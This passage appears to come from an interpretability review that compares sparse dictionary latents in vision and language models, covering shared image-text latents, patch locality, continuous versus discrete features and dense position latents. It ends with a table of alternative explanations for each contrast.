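| DINOv2, ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best dictionary fitted to CLIP | 1.06 | 0.99 |

This is good evidence that, after the special training, text directions affect what the language model reports about particular patches. The failure with ordinary training is harder to interpret, because Kravets and colleagues intervened in the first three layers of Gemma, where ordinary visual tokens do not yet resemble text. An intervention around layer 18 might have worked better.

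### Latents that respond to both images and text

Some latents respond to both images and text even when the dictionary was fitted to text alone. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. The dictionary could not have joined the two by being trained on both, so the model itself must represent them in similar directions.

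Olson and colleagues found a weaker form of this in LLaVA, in a part of their work they describe as exploratory. For most of the ImageNet categories they examined, the top 1 per cent of latents for images of a category overlapped with the top 1 per cent for text about it. Two random sets of this size would share only about 1 per cent of their members, but some latents may be strongly active on almost any input, which would also produce overlap. The overlap would be stronger evidence if it were clearly larger for a picture and text about the same category than for mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a shark and text about a piano.

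Shared latents don't show that vision and language models use the same amount of superposition. If anything, they reduce the number of features a combined model needs, because one direction represents the same concept in both images and text. A combined model could also use fewer directions by assigning the same one to two different features, one found only on image tokens and the other only on text tokens. DINOv2 could do the same with features found only on register tokens and features found only on patch tokens.

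The two kinds of token also differ in how local they are. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activates a latent such as "cat" lies on the cat. With Gemma-2-2B, it did in 93 per cent of cases for DINOv2, 70 per cent for I-JEPA (another self-supervised model) and only 20 per cent for CLIP. CLIP did somewhat better with larger language models, so the encoder isn't the only cause of its low score. Still, a CLIP patch may contain information about much of the image, which could be another reason it activates so many latents.

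### Continuous and discrete features

Many properties of images vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve or the size and position of an object. A dictionary can split such a property into almost any number of latents, much as the curve detectors of InceptionV1 divide up orientation. Language models receive text as a sequence of separate tokens from a fixed vocabulary. No token is halfway between "dog" and "piano", so a latent for either one is less likely to be an arbitrary slice of a continuous property.

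The same number of latents may therefore correspond to fewer features in a vision model. This is a difference of degree, since text also describes ordered quantities such as dates, prices and ages, and dictionaries for language models can split concepts too. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically need larger dictionaries before they get a latent. Vision dictionaries are usually trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories contain few very rare things. If they stop gaining new concepts at a smaller size than language dictionaries do, the choice of photographs may be the reason.

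Latents that are nearly always active also appear to differ between vision and language models. DINOv2's three position latents are easy to interpret, but Venhoff and colleagues treated such latents in Gemma's dictionaries as uninterpretable. They excluded every latent that was active on more than 5 per cent of their images or on more than 0.5 per cent of the text used for the descriptions. The same filter would have removed DINOv2's position latents, so interpretable dense latents in language models could easily be missed.

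The models also encode position differently. GPT-2, CLIP and DINOv2 add a learned position vector to each input token, while Gemma and Llama encode position inside attention. If always-active position latents come from the added vectors, GPT-2 should have them and Gemma should have fewer, even though both are language models.

Most of the contrasts have at least one explanation that does not involve the difference between images and text:

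| Contrast | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Early image channels are easier to read than most language-model channels | *Toy Models of Superposition*; *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | Architecture, depth of the layer, width relative to the task, different ways of judging channels |
| Image tokens activate more latents than text tokens | Joseph and colleagues | Sparsity penalty, type of dictionary, patch size, reconstruction error |
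| CLIP's class token starts sparse and becomes dense | Joseph and colleagues | Training objective, since DINO lacks the pattern; sparsity penalty |
| Reconstructions sometimes lower a vision model's loss | Joseph and colleagues | ImageNet used for both fitting and testing, the way the loss was calculated |
| Text dictionaries describe image tokens only in later layers, or never | Venhoff and colleagues; Kravets and colleagues | Choice of language model, the linear map, dictionaries fitted only to text |
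| Some latents respond to both images and text | Templeton and colleagues; Olson and colleagues | Training on both kinds of data, latents active on almost any input |
| Vision models have continuous families of latents | Gorton; Fel, Kowal and Byun | Splitting by the dictionary, fewer searches for such families in text |
| DINOv2 has readable latents that are always active | Fel, Wang and colleagues | How position enters the model, filters that remove dense latents |
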